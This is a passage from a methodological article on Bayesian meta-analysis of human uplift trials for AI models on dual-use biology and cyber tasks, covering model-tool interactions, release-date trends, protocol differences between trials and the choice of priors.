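If each developer tests only its own models, differences between model families are confounded with differences in tasks and participants. Comparing families indirectly through each trial's control group removes differences in baseline success, but not differences in how much AI helps on each task. With τ = 0.5 and one trial per family, the difference between two families has a standard deviation of at least 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, however many people take part. The 95% interval for the ratio of their odds ratios then runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate. Four trials per family would halve that standard deviation.

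A trial that includes both families compares them better, because its AI arms share the term S, which cancels out of their difference. Assuming complete cancellation is slightly optimistic, since one family may happen to suit a particular task. Network meta-analysis usually assumes that the study deviations of the two arms have a correlation of 0.5, so only part of the variation cancels.

#### Trials that do not connect

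When two groups of trials share no condition, component models can link them through a shared part, such as a search tool, but only by assuming that the effects of the parts add up. *Model selection for component network meta-analysis in connected and disconnected networks* (2022) tested this with simulations and a real medical data set. Adding interaction terms improved the fit but weakened the links between groups. Choosing the terms from the data worked poorly when the network was disconnected, and the paper recommends separate analyses in that case.

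### Combinations worse than the sum of their parts

A model and a tool that each help a little might together help a great deal. Safety policies already refer to such combinations. For example, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, from April 2025, describes what a "tool-augmented model" can do, as Anterola and colleagues show in their comparison of company thresholds.

Whether a better model and a tool together add more than the sum of their separate gains depends on the scale used to measure those gains. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If a project has two steps, each with a 10% chance, its overall chance is 1%. Suppose a better model raises the chance of the first step to 50%, and a tool does the same for the second. Either improvement alone raises the overall chance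 to 5%, a gain of 4 percentage points, while both together raise it to 25%, a gain of 24 points.

The interaction is very small on the log odds scale. Each improvement adds 1.65, and together they predict a success rate of 22%, close to the true 25%. An additive joint model can therefore represent many combinations whose interactions look large in percentage points, provided the analyst converts the results to absolute success rates at the end. A large interaction on the log odds scale needs another mechanism, such as a tool that is useless until a model is capable enough to operate it.

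#### How the prior shrinks an interaction

Suppose a four-arm trial tests an old and a new model, each with and without a tool. The tool adds 1.0 more to the log odds with the new model than with the old one, with a standard error of 0.7. That is about the precision of the 150-person example in the first section. If the prior for this interaction has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the shrunken estimate is

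1.0 × σ² / (σ² + 0.7²)

| Prior standard deviation | Shrunken estimate | 95% interval | Probability that the interaction at least doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | −0.39 to 0.70 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | −0.45 to 1.80 | 48% |

(This interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines four of the I terms in the joint model. A prior standard deviation of 0.3 for the whole corresponds to 0.15 for each term.)

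An observed value of 1.0 is almost equally probable under both priors, so it is little help in choosing between them. An analyst who gives each prior a 50% chance gets an estimate of 0.42.

The choice of prior matters most when a model and a tool are dangerous mainly in combination. Suppose 5% of controls succeed, the new model alone adds 0.7 to the log odds, and the tool added 0.5 with the old model. With no interaction, 15% of people would succeed with the new model and the tool. Adding the shrunken interaction estimate of 0.16 raises that to 17%, adding the estimate of 0.67 raises it to 25%, and adding the unshrunken 1.0 raises it to 32%. A narrow prior prevents false alarms when an analyst looks at dozens of combinations and few have a real interaction, but it also keeps the estimate of a real interaction too small until there is a lot of evidence for it.

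Interactions are not all exchangeable, either. We expect a larger interaction when a developer has trained a model to use a particular tool. Efthimiou and colleagues describe a prior that can account for this. It mixes a narrow distribution around zero with a wide one, and experts set the probability that each interaction belongs to the wide one. In the panic disorder analysis, they gave six plausible interactions a probability of 80% and excluded the rest. Before seeing the results, developers could do the same for the combinations named in their threat models.

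#### Evidence that large interactions occur

In *Morpheus.AI*, Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models with each of five tool setups. No people took part. AI agents built computer simulations of living tissue from 15 published studies, and each simulation's score, from 0 to 1, was the share of criteria it met.

The ability to run the simulator mattered more than any other tool. It raised the score of the stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 0.55 to about 0.85, and that of the smaller GPT-6 Luna from 0.11 to about 0.66. If we treat the scores as success rates, the gains in log odds are 1.5 and 2.8, so the interaction is about 1.2 in size. That would be four standard deviations from zero under the prior with a standard deviation of 0.3, but unremarkable under the prior with a standard deviation of 1.0.

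Here the weaker model gained more, so the tool narrowed the gap between the models. Testing only the stronger model would have underestimated the tool's benefit to the weaker one. The result comes from AI agents working alone with one unusual tool, so analysts can't use it to estimate the interaction between model and tool for people. But it does show that they shouldn't assume by default that interactions are small.

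### Models that improve over time

The joint model so far treats versions in a family as exchangeable, but later versions are usually better. The analyst can add a slope:

V = β × (release date − average release date) + remainder

Now β is the change in log odds ratio for each year later that a model is released, and the random effects cover only the variation that release date doesn't explain. In brms, this means adding `ai:date` to the formula. A capability index, such as a benchmark score or the computing power used in training, can replace the date.

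#### What large experiments show about predictors

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 LLMs or to no AI. Each later year of model release was associated with 8% less time per task. The reduction was about 11% a year for analytical tasks and about 5% for tasks that required using other software, though the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants had only a standard chat window, so the 5% figure doesn't describe modern agents.

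The 8% slope can include part of the difference between having any AI and having none, because Merali coded the no-AI controls with a model release date of month zero. The joint model avoids this by estimating the effect of AI access (μ) separately from the difference between older and newer models (β).

A capability index has a different weakness. If it were based on what AI does alone, it would have wrongly predicted growing uplift in quality in Merali's experiment. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point out of seven for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. People working with the models got about 4.3 whichever model they used.

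*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 LLMs. A tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by an estimated 1.59 percentage points, but there was no reliable slope among models that companies had tuned by their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted effect of a hundredfold increase in compute. The joint model therefore has to keep a remainder for each version, even when it includes a good index.

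#### Extrapolating to a new model

Suppose the average effect at the average release date is 0.6 (standard error 0.2), the slope is 0.4 per year (standard error 0.25), and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors in the average and slope are independent, the variance of a prediction x years later is

0.2² + (0.25x)² + 0.3²

| Release date | Predicted odds ratio | 95% interval |
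|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.7 |
| One year later | 2.7 | 1.2 to 6.4 |
| Two years later | 4.1 | 1.2 to 13.6 |

The intervals widen with distance, but they still depend on the trend staying linear. The old data cannot be used to predict a sudden change, such as the disappearance of the errors that held back the cloning group in the Hong trial. Extrapolating a few months ahead may be reasonable for the next version in a known family with familiar tools. For a new kind of agent, the analyst should treat the prediction as a guess to test.

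Later trials also tend to test models with later release dates, because researchers usually test current models. These trials may use different tasks or have participants who are more used to AI. If every trial tests only the newest models, the slope includes these changes too.

#### Drift during a long trial

Medical researchers have a related problem in platform trials, which run for years with a shared control group while treatments join and leave. Patients and ordinary care change over that time, so comparing a new treatment with early controls can mislead. Saville, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *The Bayesian Time Machine*, add a drift term for each period:

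log odds of success = γ + arm effect + αₜ

αₜ ~ Normal(2αₜ₋₁ − αₜ₋₂, ω²)

Here γ is the log odds for controls in the most recent period, and t counts the periods backwards from there, with α₁ set to zero. The value 2αₜ₋₁ − αₜ₋₂ extends a straight line through periods t−1 and t−2 to period t. The drift stays close to a smooth line when ω is small and can jump when ω is large.

In slides also titled *The Bayesian Time Machine*, Saville (2023) reports simulations with five treatments and ten periods. The method improved power and accuracy by about 20% compared with using only concurrent controls (those enrolled while the treatment was available). Pooling all the controls without adjustment more than doubled the mean squared error when success rates rose steadily. The method brought no benefit in a real trial of the drug budesonide for COVID-19, because the numbers were small and the treatment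 periods overlapped too little.

These drift terms are useful when one uplift trial runs for many months. They adjust for changes that affect every arm equally, such as better search engines or more able recruits. An ordinary pool of separate trials doesn't need these terms, because each trial has its own baseline.

The method assumes that each treatment's effect stays constant over time. Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022), in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, warn that estimates can be badly biased if trends differ between arms, and that trials rarely have the power to detect such differences. Such differences are likely in uplift trials, because people may get better at using AI while the controls stay the same. An arm labelled "latest models" would also break the assumption, because the treatment itself would change. Each arm should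 therefore offer a fixed version, and the main analysis should use concurrent controls unless there is a good reason to expect equal trends. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* examines a model that lets treatment effects vary randomly over time, which is a sensible second analysis.

### Designs that help

The most useful change is to put several AI arms and one control group in the same trial. Suppose 200 people are available to test two models, and about 30% succeed. In two separate trials with 50 people per arm, the standard error for the difference between the models is 0.62 on the log-odds scale, before adding any variation between studies. In one trial with three arms of about 67, it is 0.38. The standard error for comparing each model with the controls also falls, from 0.44 to 0.38.

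Successive trials should have a model version in common. If a spring trial tests version 1 of a family, the autumn trial should test version 1 again alongside version 2. The comparison within the autumn trial then measures progress between versions, and the repeated arm shows how much the effect of the same model changes from one trial to the next. Repeating the old model takes more participants, but without it the analyst can't tell whether a change in the effect comes from a better model or from differences between the trials.

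Researchers can also use the joint model to choose which combination to test next. In the five-cell grid, the estimate for C with the agent has a standard deviation of 0.63. One more trial of the same size would reduce it to 0.36 by testing that combination, but only to 0.58 by testing A with the agent. Developers would therefore learn much more about the combination that worries them most by testing it directly than by borrowing from other combinations. However, testing A with the agent would complete a square of two families and two tools and give the first direct measurement of an interaction.

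In the post for METR, Righetti proposes twice-yearly trials, which fit these designs because each would test several models together. Four leading AI models came out while the Active Site trial was running, so a separate trial for every release is unrealistic. Companies could pool the funding. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a "continuous" trial could keep recruiting participants and give them new models as they came out.

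Righetti argues that most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place. This holds for the logistics, but each extra arm still needs enough people for a useful estimate. A continuous trial would work best if it always kept a control arm open and kept each model in use for some months after its successor arrived. People recruited during the overlap would be randomly assigned to the old or new model, which would give the joint statistical model a direct estimate of the improvement.

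According to METR's post, a delay between a model's release and its trial is acceptable only if the company can tighten safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it would need the trial, or a defensible extrapolation, before release.

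## Handling differences between study protocols

The joint model accounts for differences in the AI and its tools, but trials also differ in who takes part, what they do, how long they have and what the control group can use. Some of these differences shift the measured effect, some add noise, and others mean that two trials measure different effects.

### What differs between trials

| Difference | Main consequence |
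|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | Changes the question, because the result applies to different people |
| Hours allowed | Changes the question, and can move the effect either way |
| Training in using AI | Shifts the effect, probably upwards |
| Safeguards on or off | Changes the question, and refusals probably lower the effect |
| Written plan or hands-on work | Changes the question |
| Graders | Add noise, or shift the effect if they can tell the arms apart |
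| AI answers in the control group's internet | Shift the effect towards zero, or change the question if they belong in the baseline |

The studies' definitions of a novice barely overlap. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, so a biology graduate who had hardly worked in a laboratory could take part. For their biology tasks, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in the life sciences but excluded anyone who had completed a major. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the ten people who answered nearly all the short questions had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, and several might not have met Gupta and colleagues' course requirement.

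Giving participants more time can widen or narrow the gap between arms. On most of the computer-based tasks, scores rose over time for people with AI and stayed flat for the controls, so a longer session would show more uplift. In the laboratory, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, so part of its lead was speed, and a longer trial might have let the controls catch up.

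The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, while the computer-based study left the safeguards on. This difference may have mattered little in 2025, because about 90% of the participants with AI in the computer-based study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. It could matter much more for models with stronger safeguards.

Noisy grading also lowers the standardised differences that analysts use for written plans. If a fraction r of the variance in scores reflects real differences between plans and the rest is grading error, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by √r. With r = 0.6, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations appears as 0.39, and the converted odds ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Two trials with equal uplift can therefore give different results if one had less consistent graders.

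The analyst has to choose a baseline for the control group. McCaslin and colleagues note that some studies keep AI out by allowing controls only "2023 level online resources". Comparing against this baseline measures the total effect of AI. A developer who wants to know how much a new model adds to what everybody already has might prefer a baseline that includes the AI answers in ordinary search engines.

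If the baseline is work without AI, any AI use by controls biases the estimated uplift. This bias was probably tiny in the Hong trial. The four controls who admitted using AI did so in at most a quarter of their sessions, or about 1.3% of all control sessions. By contrast, AI answers in a search engine would reach nearly every control participant.

### Testing exchangeability on two real trials

Exchangeability requires only that we can't predict from the studies' designs which effects will be larger; the studies and their effects can differ. An analyst can check this by giving experts the methods sections without the results and asking them to rank the studies by expected effect. If the experts agree on a ranking for good reasons, the studies are not exchangeable without further adjustment.

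The computer-based study and the Hong trial fail this test. Most people who read the two designs would expect more uplift on the computer-based tasks, because a chatbot can answer a multiple-choice question by itself but can't handle cells or pipettes. On most of the computer-based task sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who used AI. Both studies used leading models of mid-2025, so progress in AI explains little of the difference between them.

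The results agree with that expectation. The computer-based odds ratio was 4.16. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 is a risk ratio, but the five laboratory tasks also average an odds ratio of about 1.4. The computer-based odds ratio is 3.0 times as large, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.4 if the laboratory average has a standard error of about 0.3 on the log scale, which roughly allows for the same people doing all five tasks. Under that assumption, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

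The trials also differed in participants, hours and safeguards, so hands-on work may not fully explain the difference in their results. Effects varied widely within the computer-based study too, with no measurable benefit on the long virology task.

#### Why the average is no use

Averaging the two results on the log scale gives an odds ratio of 2.4, which is too low for people answering questions at a computer and too high for people working in a laboratory. The average also depends on which studies researchers happen to run. If three more computer-based studies found the same odds ratio of 4.16, an equally weighted average would rise to 3.3, although AI would be no more helpful than before. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, make a similar point about models that combine human and animal studies, where the overall average seems relevant to neither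 humans nor animals.

An analyst who wants the effect on a whole project also needs a separate estimate for each stage, because the average doesn't describe a project that needs both kinds of work. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at a planning stage from 5% to 17%, and at a laboratory stage from 10% to 14%. If both stages must succeed and are independent, the overall chance rises from 0.5% to 2.4%, a nearly fivefold increase that is proportionally larger than the increase at either stage.

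### Whether to compare different study types at all

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies should not be compared directly. They want future evaluations to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and to report results for each type of user. For example, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

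Medical statisticians have a standard reply to the objection that studies differ too much to pool. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, write that requiring perfect similarity would make meta-analysis impossible, and that random-effects models, which include the basic partial-pooling model, exist to combine varied studies. They think the decision to pool should depend on whether the combined question is meaningful. In their example, diabetes and chronic lung disease are different conditions, but a review could sensibly ask whether remote care helps people with chronic diseases in general.

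Chan and colleagues are right to reject a single average across study types, but a ban on comparison goes too far. Their own review compares study types when it cites the same two trials to suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That comparison is reasonable, and a statistical model can improve it by making the assumptions explicit and providing an interval.

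Brini and Leung are right about studies of the same type. Two laboratory trials may use different techniques and recruit in different cities, and we may have no idea which will show more uplift. A random-effects model suits this kind of variation, but not a difference whose direction we can predict, unless the analyst adds a term for it. The remote-care example also works because a health service might fund one programme for both conditions, whereas no safety decision depends on the average of a quiz and a laboratory course.

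### Remedies

An analyst can handle protocol differences in several ways, ordered here roughly from most to least drastic. Most are illustrated with an invented example in which the analyst wants to estimate the effect of AI on laboratory work. Two laboratory trials have log odds ratios of 0.3 (standard error 0.4) and 0.5 (standard error 0.5), and a group of computer-based trials has a pooled log odds ratio of 1.4 (standard error 0.2).

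#### Restrict the set

The simplest remedy is to use only the two laboratory trials. With τ = 0.3, their average log odds ratio is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.38, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5 (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1). This estimate measures the intended effect but is imprecise. Strict inclusion rules also require an arbitrary cut-off and do not correct flaws in the remaining trials.

#### Add protocol features as predictors

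A regression on study features, called meta-regression, keeps all the trials:

θᵢ = β₀ + β₁hᵢ + Sᵢ

Here hᵢ is 1 for hands-on trials and 0 for computer-based ones, β₁ is the difference between the two types, and Sᵢ is the remaining variation between studies. In the example, β₁ is 0.38 − 1.4 = −1.02, with a standard error of 0.43. In brms, the analyst would add `ai:hands_on` to the joint model.

If β₁ has no informative prior, this gives almost the same laboratory estimate as restricting the set did. The benefit comes from the other terms, because computer-based trials can help estimate the differences between model families and tools, as long as those differences are about the same in the laboratory.

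A study-level predictor may show a pattern across trials that doesn't hold for individual people. Trials whose participants are more experienced on average might show more uplift, even if experienced people gain less than beginners within every trial. Villner and Bottai warn of this kind of reversal for participants' average age.

#### Give each type a separate but linked effect

A three-level model gives each study type its own average and assumes that these averages vary around a common one:

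θᵢₖ ~ Normal(θₖ, τ²)

θₖ ~ Normal(μ, v²)

θᵢₖ is the true effect in study i of type k, θₖ is the average for that type, and v is the standard deviation between types. The analyst reports the laboratory average and ignores μ. How much the computer-based trials affect it depends on v:

| Standard deviation between types, v | Laboratory odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.2 |
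| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.2 |

Two types provide almost no information about v, so the prior largely determines the answer. The value 0.2 gives a narrow interval, but it assumes that the types hardly differ, which the real contrast above contradicts. With more plausible values, linking the types adds little. The model also treats the types as exchangeable, so it includes no expectation that computer-based uplift will be larger.

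A better link would come from trials that measure both outcomes. Medical researchers do this when an early marker might predict a later result. The model in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* predicts the effect on the final outcome from the effect on the marker:

laboratory effect = λ₀ + λ₁ × computer-based effect + remainder

If λ₁ is close to zero, uplift on a computer-based test does not predict uplift in the laboratory. Estimating λ₁ requires several trials, with different models or tools, in which participants do both kinds of task.

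#### Model known biases

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) gives a method for using studies that are flawed or don't quite address the target question. The analyst writes down the target question and a short protocol for an ideal version of each study. Internal biases are differences between the real study and its ideal version, such as controls who use AI. External biases are differences between the ideal version and the target question, such as participants with too much training. Subject experts can judge the external biases from the short protocols without seeing any results.

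For each bias, assessors consider what apparent effect it could produce if the true effect were zero. They mark a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it, a 67% range, because people judge such ranges better than 95% ones. On the log scale, the middle of the range is the expected bias m, and half its width is the standard deviation b. For independent biases, the model is

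yᵢ ~ Normal(θ + sum of m, sᵢ² + sum of b² + τ²)

Suppose a trial of written plans has an odds ratio of 2.0, or 0.69 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.30. Controls may try less hard because they know they don't have the AI, and an assessor thinks this alone could produce an odds ratio between 0.9 and 1.4. Graders may also recognise and favour AI-written text, which could produce an odds ratio between 1.0 and 1.2.

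| Bias | Expected size, m | Standard deviation, b |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort by controls | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Graders who favour AI text | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The adjusted effect is 0.69 − 0.21 = 0.48, and its standard error is √(0.30² + 0.24²) = 0.38. The odds ratio falls from 2.0 (1.1 to 3.6) to 1.6 (0.8 to 3.4). More participants would reduce the standard error of the unadjusted effect (0.30) but not that of the adjustment (0.24).

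Some biases are proportional to the effect. AI use by the control group reduces the measured benefit, but it creates no bias if AI doesn't help. If the controls get a fifth of the benefit, the analyst divides the log odds ratio by 0.8. This correction alone would raise the odds ratio in the trial above from 2.0 to 2.4.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on eight studies of a preventive injection in pregnancy, only one of them randomised. Adjustment changed the pooled odds ratio for the harmful outcome from 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56), so the treatment still looked effective. However, the adjusted results carried only about as much information as 40% of the original cases. The estimated variation between studies fell to zero. The British authorities had relied mainly on the two most relevant studies, which gave an odds ratio of 0.37 (0.21 to 0.65). On the log scale, that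 interval is narrower than the adjusted one from all eight studies because it isn't adjusted for those two studies' biases.

The method's results are only as reliable as the assessors' judgement, and in this example the four assessors were the paper's own authors. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, a later application of the method, an assessor who thought studies of adults had no bearing on children could effectively give them zero weight by marking a very wide range. An analyst could treat computer-based trials the same way when the question is about laboratory work.

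Biases that all the trials share need extra care because the formula treats each trial's bias as independent. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most hands-on uplift studies to recruit college students, who are probably well motivated and already know how to use AI. If the resulting bias is the same in every trial and has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the pooled effect can't fall below 0.3, however many trials are pooled.

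#### Discount less relevant studies

A power prior reduces the weight of earlier or less relevant data. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* gives the general form:

π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

L(θ | D₀) is the likelihood, the probability of the earlier data D₀ for each possible effect θ, and π₀ is the prior before those data. ∝ means "is proportional to". The analysis ignores the earlier data when a₀ is 0 and uses them in full when it is 1. A study of 100 people with a₀ = 0.3 counts roughly as 30 people, an interpretation given in *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*. If an estimate's error is normally distributed, discounting divides its standard error by √a₀.

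Applied to the computer-based trials in the example, the discount changes the laboratory odds ratio as follows:

| Weight a₀ | Laboratory odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.3 |

Even a weight (a₀) of 0.1 raises the estimate noticeably, because discounting makes the computer-based result less precise without correcting its upward bias. Power priors therefore suit differences that aren't expected to shift results in a particular direction, such as a slightly different group of recruits. They also don't limit the influence of a very large study. At a weight of 0.1, a study of 5,000 people still counts as 500, whereas a bias term with a fixed standard deviation caps the study's weight. The value of a₀ is hard to justify, so the analyst should show results for several values.

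#### Let a study opt out

The mildest remedy keeps every study in the model but allows for the possibility that one doesn't belong. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed a mixture for trials with several groups of patients. Adapted to uplift trials, it is

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²) with probability πᵢ

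θᵢ ~ Normal(mᵢ, vᵢ) with probability 1 − πᵢ

In the first case, the study is exchangeable with the others and shares information with them. In the second, it has its own prior with mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and shares no information. Good evidence for choosing πᵢ is rare, so *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* suggests 0.5 for every group. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) cites a proof that if πᵢ is given a distribution, only the mean of that distribution affects the result, so doing this doesn't help.

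Suppose the other trials have an average log odds ratio of 0.35 with τ = 0.3, and a new trial finds 1.43, an odds ratio of 4.2. The separate prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Standard error of the new trial | Probability that it belongs with the others | Odds ratio, ordinary partial pooling | Odds ratio, with opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 12% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

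If the new trial is precise, the data show that it probably doesn't belong to the group, and its estimate stays close to its own result. But a small trial has too little data to move the probability of belonging from the analyst's initial 50%. Most uplift trials are small, so letting a trial opt out of the group helps protect against one large, surprising study but is a poor substitute for judging in advance which studies belong together. The opt-out also makes predictions less certain, because the next study might not belong to the group either.

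### Why a few trials cannot support many predictors

The table at the start of this section lists seven differences, but a pool may contain only four to eight uplift trials. Brini and Leung cite a rule of thumb from the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, of at least ten studies per predictor. By that rule, even eight trials are too few to include any one of the differences as a predictor.

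Even a single yes-or-no predictor leaves a lot of uncertainty. If each trial has a standard error of 0.4, τ is 0.4, and three trials are hands-on and three computer-based, the 95% interval for the ratio of their odds ratios runs from 40% of the estimate to 2.5 times it. If only one of the six is hands-on, the interval runs from 30% to 3.4 times. Testing all seven features in turn also risks false findings. Even if none of them matters, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 30%, assuming independent tests at the 5% level.

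Protocol features also tend to vary together. The Hong trial combined hands-on work, eight weeks of sessions and models without safety classifiers, while the computer-based study limited each task to 13 hours or less and left the safeguards on. Adding participants to both trials would not show which of these differences affected the results. The protocols weren't randomly assigned to the trials either, so comparing the trials can't establish what caused a difference in their results.

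With so few trials, the analyst should probably either include only trials of one type of task, or choose a single predictor before seeing the results and give it an informative prior. Bias ranges can account for the smaller differences between protocols.

### What a common protocol would gain

If researchers agreed on a definition of a novice, a baseline, a time limit and a scoring rule, the true effects would vary less from trial to trial. Suppose six trials each have a standard error of 0.4. Using a common protocol instead of varied ones might reduce τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across trials, from 0.6 to 0.2.

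| Between-study standard deviation, τ | Standard error of the average | 95% interval for a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.29 | Estimate divided or multiplied by 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | Estimate divided or multiplied by 1.7 |

Researchers using varied protocols would need about 16 trials to estimate the average uplift as precisely as six trials that share a protocol. Even with unlimited trials, their interval for the uplift in a new setting would extend a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate.

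Researchers would first have to agree on the meaning of terms such as "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions. The paper offers its 33 guidelines as a blueprint for common standards.

If every trial followed the same protocol with the same unrepresentative task, the results would agree closely and τ would be small, but the pooled estimate would still be wrong for real projects. The narrow interval for a new setting would apply only to new trials that used the same protocol. It would be safer for every trial to include one shared task and baseline, and at least one task of its own.

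Trials could also vary some features on purpose. If each of six trials randomly gave half its AI arm a training course, the analyst would have six randomised estimates of the effect of training. Researchers can't assign experience, but they could recruit beginners and more advanced students for the same trial and compare their uplift. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that varied groups require much larger samples.

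## Choosing the priors

A Bayesian model needs a prior for every unknown quantity. The priors would hardly matter with hundreds of trials, but they affect the results when there are only four or eight. It is safest to translate each prior into success rates and odds ratios, and to drop any prior that implies something absurd.

The defaults below suit pooled trials of one broad type, such as laboratory work by novices. They apply on the log odds scale, with the AI indicator coded 0 for controls and 1 for AI arms. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, and its scale is the standard deviation of the full curve.

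| Quantity | Default prior | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds of success in each control group | Normal, mean −1.5, standard deviation 1.5 | Typical success rate 18%, with a 95% range from 1% to 81% |
| Average effect, μ | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Odds ratio between 0.14 and 7.1 |
| τ in the basic model | Half-normal, scale 0.5 | True odds ratios within a factor of 3.0 of the average |
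| Standard deviation between tools | Half-normal, scale 0.5 | Within a factor of 3.0 |
| Standard deviation between families | Half-normal, scale 0.4 | Within a factor of 2.4 |
| Standard deviations for versions, interactions and, in the joint model, studies | Half-normal, scale 0.3 each | Within a factor of 1.9 each |

The factors are 95% ranges that allow for uncertainty about the standard deviation. Only the prior for τ has much published support. The others are judgements that an analyst should vary.

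### Control-group success and the average effect

On the log odds scale, a very wide prior favors success rates near 0% or 100%, although analysts often choose one hoping to stay neutral. If the prior for the log odds of control-group success has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, about a third of simulated control groups of 50 people have no successes, and another third have no failures. The default prior in the table covers the range of control-group success rates that Hong and colleagues found, from 7% for RNA measurement to 78% for pipetting. It applies separately to each trial's baseline.

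A standard deviation of 10 is just as odd for the average effect. It puts about half the prior probability on odds ratios above 1,000 or below 1/1,000. Gelman (2006) notes in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that in most applications we can be sure an effect on the log-odds scale is smaller than 10. This prior puts almost a third of its probability beyond that. The default standard deviation of 1 easily accommodates the odds ratio of 4.16 from the computer-based study. In the four-trial example with τ = 0.5, this default lowers the average odds ratio from 1.7 to 1.6.

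### Simulating trials from the priors

Some absurdities appear only when several priors act together, so the analyst should simulate whole trials before fitting any data. Each simulation draws a value of μ and of τ, then an effect and a baseline for each trial, and finally the number of successes in each arm. In brms, the priors for the basic model are

```
prior(normal(-1.5, 1.5), class = b) +
prior(normal(0, 1), class = b, coef = ai) +
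prior(normal(0, 0.5), class = sd)
```

With `sample_prior = "only"`, brms draws from these priors without using the data. brms automatically keeps only the positive half of the third prior.

The analyst then asks someone who knows the subject whether the simulated trials look possible. Under the defaults, about 6% of control groups of 50 have no successes, and about 4% of trials have a true odds ratio above 10 or below 0.1. Both figures seem reasonable. If the baseline and the average effect each had a standard deviation of 10 instead, AI would move the success rate from under 1% to over 99%, or the reverse, in about one trial in twenty.

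### Why a few trials say so little about τ

For each value of τ, we can calculate how probable the observed results are, averaging over all possible values of μ. Apart from a constant, this likelihood is

L(τ) = exp(−Q/2) / √[(product of the variances) × (sum of the weights)]

Each variance is sᵢ² + τ², each weight is one over that variance, and Q is the weighted sum of squared distances from the average. In the four-trial example with τ = 0.5, the product of the variances is 0.111, the weights add up to 7.20 and Q is 1.21. The likelihood is therefore 0.545/√(0.111 × 7.20) = 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.90 for τ = 0 and 0.25 for τ = 1.

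Suppose for simplicity that these are the only possible values. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior:

| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| First analyst's prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First analyst's posterior | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Second analyst's prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
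| Second analyst's posterior | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Both analysts moved towards smaller values of τ, but they still disagree. The first analyst's prior favoured τ = 0 over τ = 1 by six to one, while the second's favoured τ = 1 by five to one. The data favour τ = 0 by less than four to one. The analysts' average odds ratios are close, at 1.6 and 1.7, but their predictions for a new setting differ much more, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.76 on the log scale.

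### Half-normal, half-Cauchy and inverse-gamma

Choosing a prior for τ is easier with a sense of how much studies differ at a given value. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) calculate the typical gap between two randomly chosen studies. If τ is 0.5, their true odds ratios typically differ by a factor of 1.6. If τ is 1, the factor is 2.6. The paper also cites an older classification in which values from 0.1 to 0.5 are reasonable, values from 0.5 to 1 are fairly high, and values above 1 are fairly extreme. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 gives these three ranges probabilities of 52%, 27% and 5%.

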